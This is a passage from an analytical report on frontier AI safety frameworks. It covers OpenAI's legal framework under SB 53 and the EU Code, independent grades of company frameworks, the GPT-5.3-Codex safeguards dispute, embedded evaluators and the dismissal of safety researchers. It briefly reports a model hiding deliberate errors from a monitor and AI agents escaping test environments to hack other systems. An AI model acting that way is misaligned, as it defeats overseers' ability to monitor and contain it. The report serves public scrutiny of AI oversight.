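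Because of this, the two documents can lead to different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement, but the model's ability to hide deliberate errors from a monitor fits the part of Tier 2 about evading monitoring, even if it did not match an expert's work.

Astra's Critical rating in September 2026 implies that it had reached cyber Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the May text. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI needs a fourth.

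Harmful manipulation has no tiers, although the Code requires them for each of the four named risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses influence operations better than testing beforehand. It reasoned similarly when it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Google already has a manipulation threshold, so it is possible to write one, even if it is difficult to measure.

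### One text for regulators and another for the company

When OpenAI announced the legal text, it noted that the Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Keeping the two documents separate is sensible because OpenAI can experiment with the Preparedness Framework and set ambitious goals in it without risking a fine whenever it falls short, and regulators get a document organised around their definitions. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the legal text.

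However, OpenAI's strictest rule, the halt to development at Critical, is not in the document it has designated under SB 53. That document describes nearly the same capabilities at Tier 3 but requires no halt. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve further development when the risk is acceptable. If OpenAI broke the halt rule, it could argue that it had not violated its "frontier AI framework" in the legal sense.

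A court might disagree, because SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition. OpenAI also writes that the two texts "together describe" its practices. The ban on misleading statements applies to anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document.

The same uncertainty affects which changes OpenAI must explain. The company must publicly justify a material change to the legal text within 30 days. If only that text counts, OpenAI could delete the halt rule from the Preparedness Framework and have no legal duty to explain why.

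The public document is only a summary for EU purposes, so the AI Office presumably has a fuller third text, which may contain the missing manipulation tiers or a fourth cyber tier. Outsiders have to compare the two public documents to learn what OpenAI has promised, and they may still miss commitments that appear only in the third, which they cannot read.

### Does legal force make promises firmer?

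In theory, SB 53 could encourage companies to promise less. It punishes a company for breaking its own promises but does not require strict ones, so a company takes the least legal risk by promising very little. A lawyer reviewing a draft has good reason to replace "will" with "may".

OpenAI's legal text shows some signs of this. The table compares it with what the Code asks of signatories.

| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's public text |
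|---|---|---|
| Quick tests during a model's life | Signatories "will" run them at suitable trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Safeguards for each tier | The framework must describe them in outline | OpenAI describes its safeguards in general, without linking them to tiers |
| Six-monthly update for the most capable models | Required, with a few exceptions, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools and other resources are unchanged | OpenAI decides whether to update, and sees no need if capabilities have not "materially changed" |

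Some of these gaps may exist only because the public text is a summary. The legal text is firmer than the Preparedness Framework in places. OpenAI commits to assessing it every year, publishing changes with reasons within 30 days, and drawing up a plan to fix any failure to follow it that the company identifies for EU purposes. Manipulation and loss of control are now in a document with legal force, although manipulation has no tiers.

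The laws may have changed other companies' frameworks too, but the evidence is hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law made them write more. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The possibility of a lawsuit over such a promise was one more reason to withdraw it, although Anthropic did not give that as its reason. Companies had also weakened promises before any of these laws applied, as OpenAI did with its promise on audits in April 2025.

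The laws seem to have led companies to make firmer commitments about procedure, such as when to report and how to explain a change, but not about what would make them stop. This is roughly what the American laws require. The Code goes further, and the AI Office could push signatories towards firmer thresholds by rejecting vague ones. In Illinois, auditors may have a similar effect from 2028, because they will find it hard to certify that a company has kept a promise to act "as appropriate". But companies could respond to the audits by promising only things that are easy to check.

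## What do the frameworks leave unspecified, and have companies kept to them?

Most frontier safety frameworks do not state how much risk the company will accept or how well its safeguards must work. Without those details, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. The best-documented dispute so far, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, concerned a passage that OpenAI called ambiguous. Companies have failed to keep simpler promises, such as publishing test results when they release a model.

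### What most frameworks include

In December 2025 METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| A way of updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
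| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The gap in the last row weakens everything above it, because a company that tests a model half-heartedly may never discover that the model has crossed a threshold.

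These counts are out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and had published no newer edition of the comparison by November 2026. Excluding Anthropic, which has since dropped its general promise to pause, eight companies have conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development.

A yes-or-no count also treats very different promises alike. Microsoft and Naver both count as having conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft writes that it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Naver writes that it should deploy systems only if their safeguards have proven effective, but it says cases in which it should not deploy a system may arise "in theory", and it does not promise to pause development. Google DeepMind listed examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, so readers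 have to infer that it would otherwise stop.

Meta's promise to stop includes an unusual step. If a model seems to uniquely enable a dangerous scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still prevent a catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. This could correct a badly set threshold, but it also lets Meta change the test after a model has failed it.

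### Independent grades

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework could score from 0% to 100% on a criterion, with 0% meaning that it did not mention the subject. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four equally weighted parts, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process.

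Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose an aspirational standard that older industries took decades to reach, so it is fairer to compare these scores with what they call the "peer ceiling" than with 100%. The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion. For example, it would take its description of weight security from Amazon (74%), its elicitation methods from OpenAI (90%) and its testing schedule from Anthropic (100%). That company would score 54%, three times the median.

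The companies scored lowest on things that almost none of them had written down. None scored above 10% on having a process to discover new kinds of risk, or on setting a numerical standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

The scores measure what companies promise on paper. A company can earn marks for a threshold that is far too high, or lose them because it doesn't publish its good practices. The researchers did the study at SaferAI, which had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third. The researchers disclosed this connection and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. SaferAI had also rated companies earlier in 2025. It gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%, and rated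 no company better than "weak". Those ratings don't independently confirm the study, because SaferAI produced both.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, only four of which were about frameworks. The institute averaged the experts' grades. The table shows the index's results beside those of Stelling and colleagues. A dash means the assessment did not include the company.

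| Company | Stelling and colleagues, framework | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
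| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | – | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest in both assessments, although Stelling and colleagues graded the Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The assessments differ on Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for publishing concrete threat scenarios and marked Google down for wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

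The index's letter grades can make small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C, but the Future of Life Institute says the company scored 2.28, and a C+ begins at 2.3. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for frameworks, although neither had published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for "moving goalposts" by weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause. They recommended that OpenAI stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google make clear who can halt a deployment independently of its executives. Their evidence ended on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Astra was rated Critical.

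The institute is not neutral on catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on the issue, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their scores.

One of the four, Mistral, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add the controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable defence of publishing model weights, but it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the framework it promised in Seoul in 2024. Publishing weights arguably makes a framework more important, because a company cannot recall them afterwards.

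### No accepted probability of harm

The largest gap is that no company states what probability of a catastrophe it would accept. A capability threshold describes only what a model can do. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size, and a company could express it as a limit on expected deaths.

Suppose Alder, the invented company, decides that a release may add at most five expected deaths a year. Alder estimates that without safeguards, Alder-4 would raise the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 5,000 people by 0.5 percentage points, adding 25 expected deaths a year (0.005 × 5,000). To meet the limit, its safeguards must prevent at least 80% of these additional outbreaks. If they prevent 90%, the model adds 2.5 expected deaths a year and Alder can release it.

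From a capability threshold alone, Alder would have known that it needed safeguards, but not that they had to be at least 80% effective. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how effective safeguards must be, and OpenAI gives figures for the size of a severe harm but no acceptable probability. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI also gave no acceptable probability, though it did give figures for harm from misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplies likelihood by severity and observability, but did not seem to apply it to particular scenarios.

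*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much risk is too much. However, nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, so the paper recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. It also says that regulators would ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

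Stelling and colleagues gave two further reasons for stating a limit. A company that chooses its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, and publishing that level lets outsiders challenge it. A published limit also makes it obvious when the company later relaxes its standards.

Alder's calculation shows why companies hesitate. If the model raises the chance of an outbreak by three percentage points rather than 0.5, it adds 150 expected deaths without safeguards. With safeguards it adds 15, which is still three times the limit. Alder has no record of AI-assisted outbreaks from which to judge which estimate is closer to the truth. A company that wants to release its model could choose the lower estimate and present the result as scientific.

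Many people would accept a 0.5% chance of 5,000 deaths more readily than a 0.0005% chance of five million, though both come to 25 expected deaths. Alder might therefore need a separate, stricter limit for the largest disasters. If ten companies each reached a limit of five expected deaths a year, together they would add 50, which is one reason to let a regulator set the limit for the whole industry.

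Koessler et al.'s approach seems right for now. A company could publish its estimates as ranges, show how it used them to choose its capability thresholds, and set firm numbers for things it can measure, such as how often expert attackers get past its safeguards and how quickly it fixes the weaknesses they find. OpenAI has already published a refusal rate for Astra, so adding a minimum acceptable rate would be a small step.

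### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of California's SB 53.

OpenAI treated GPT‑5.3‑Codex as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this meant "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project argued that these did not include the safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might deceive people or sabotage safety work.

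The dispute is about two neighbouring cells in a table in OpenAI's framework. The safeguards cell for High cybersecurity requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risks cell describes how a model might get past OpenAI's systems for confining and monitoring it, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction.

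OpenAI reads the words in the risk cell to mean that a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it is both High for cybersecurity and capable of long-range autonomy. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, so the safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report.

Another part of the framework offers some support for this. OpenAI's table of Research Categories lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any Tracked Category. For cybersecurity, the report would be redundant if a High rating already required the safeguards. But the same response applies to models rated High for biology or self-improvement, where it would not be redundant, so the evidence is inconclusive.

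The Midas Project's reading is still the more natural one. OpenAI listed the requirement in the requirements column and did not limit it there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI could have amended the framework before releasing the model. It had not published an amended version by early December, ten months later.

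OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also thin. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. In the system card, OpenAI advertised the new model's ability to take on "long-running tasks", although finishing a long programming job is easier than running a cyberattack alone.

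OpenAI applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It assumed that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, although it couldn't show this, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy, although it couldn't measure that ability properly. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading of the table.

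The complaint also has a weakness. The Midas Project objected to the model's release, but the requirement concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, so a release to customers would not by itself break it. How widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model matters more, and it would be surprising if they had made little use of the company's best coding model.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies write their own plans and only requires them to follow those plans and be honest about it. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May 2026, OpenAI designated a separate document as its official framework under the law, so anyone making a similar complaint today would also have to establish which document applies.

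### Late reports and escaped agents

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an industry-wide pattern in which companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. This is evidence of repeated failures, but not of how common they are, because the group looks for violations and has less reason to record kept promises.

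Some failures are easier to establish than the GPT-5.3-Codex case because they do not depend on interpretation. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues noted, it had committed to sharing its test results. It published a card later. Grok 4's results in cybersecurity tests also exceeded specific capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. xAI may have had a good reason to remove them, but the timing raises the suspicion that it did so because Grok 4 had already exceeded them.

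Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025, experimental and published a model card about three weeks later. The label did little to protect people already using the model, since a risk in a finished product usually exists in an experimental one too. If companies could delay safety reports by calling releases experimental, they could do so for almost any model.

Outsiders can't use a framework to judge a release until they have the test results. If a company publishes its report after millions of people have started using the model, any criticism comes too late to affect the decision to release it. A late report still matters less than a missing safeguard, and the company may have finished its tests on time.

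In Anthropic's most serious known lapse, the company's biological weapons classifiers were missing from its contractors' platforms for almost a year. Anthropic found and disclosed this itself, so candid companies may look worse in the public record than secretive ones.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that the Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that such testing falls under EU law's exemption for research.

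A Commission investigation would determine whether either company broke European law, not whether it broke its framework. But the Commission could demand internal records that a watchdog or journalist has no power to obtain, and those records might show whether the companies followed their own procedures.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access on 12 September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI then set out seven principles for how it wanted assessors to work, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The four organisations in the pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November have quite different tasks.

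| Organisation | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
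| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations and the value of their work, but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

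Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude.

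Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over awkward facts that its employees remember but nobody recorded.

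Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seemed able to talk to its employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. She said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

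Even limited access can be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Both companies rely on such monitoring when they argue that their models are safe.

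However, none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. They may find relevant evidence, such as monitoring that doesn't work, but nobody has asked them to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards or whether OpenAI halted enough work on Astra. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for instance, describes a review of alignment tests.

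The US government may provide a broader check. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. How much the auditors add will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on whether a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

### The October dismissals

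Five weeks before announcing the assessors, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

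The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and how it treated other employees who did the same.

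Whoever is right, an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute over contact with an evaluator will probably be more careful about what they say to the next evaluator. Employees can at least see from the approved list in Apollo's agreement which conversations OpenAI allows. But OpenAI controls the list, so an employee who thinks the company has broken its framework may need the company's permission to tell the assessors.
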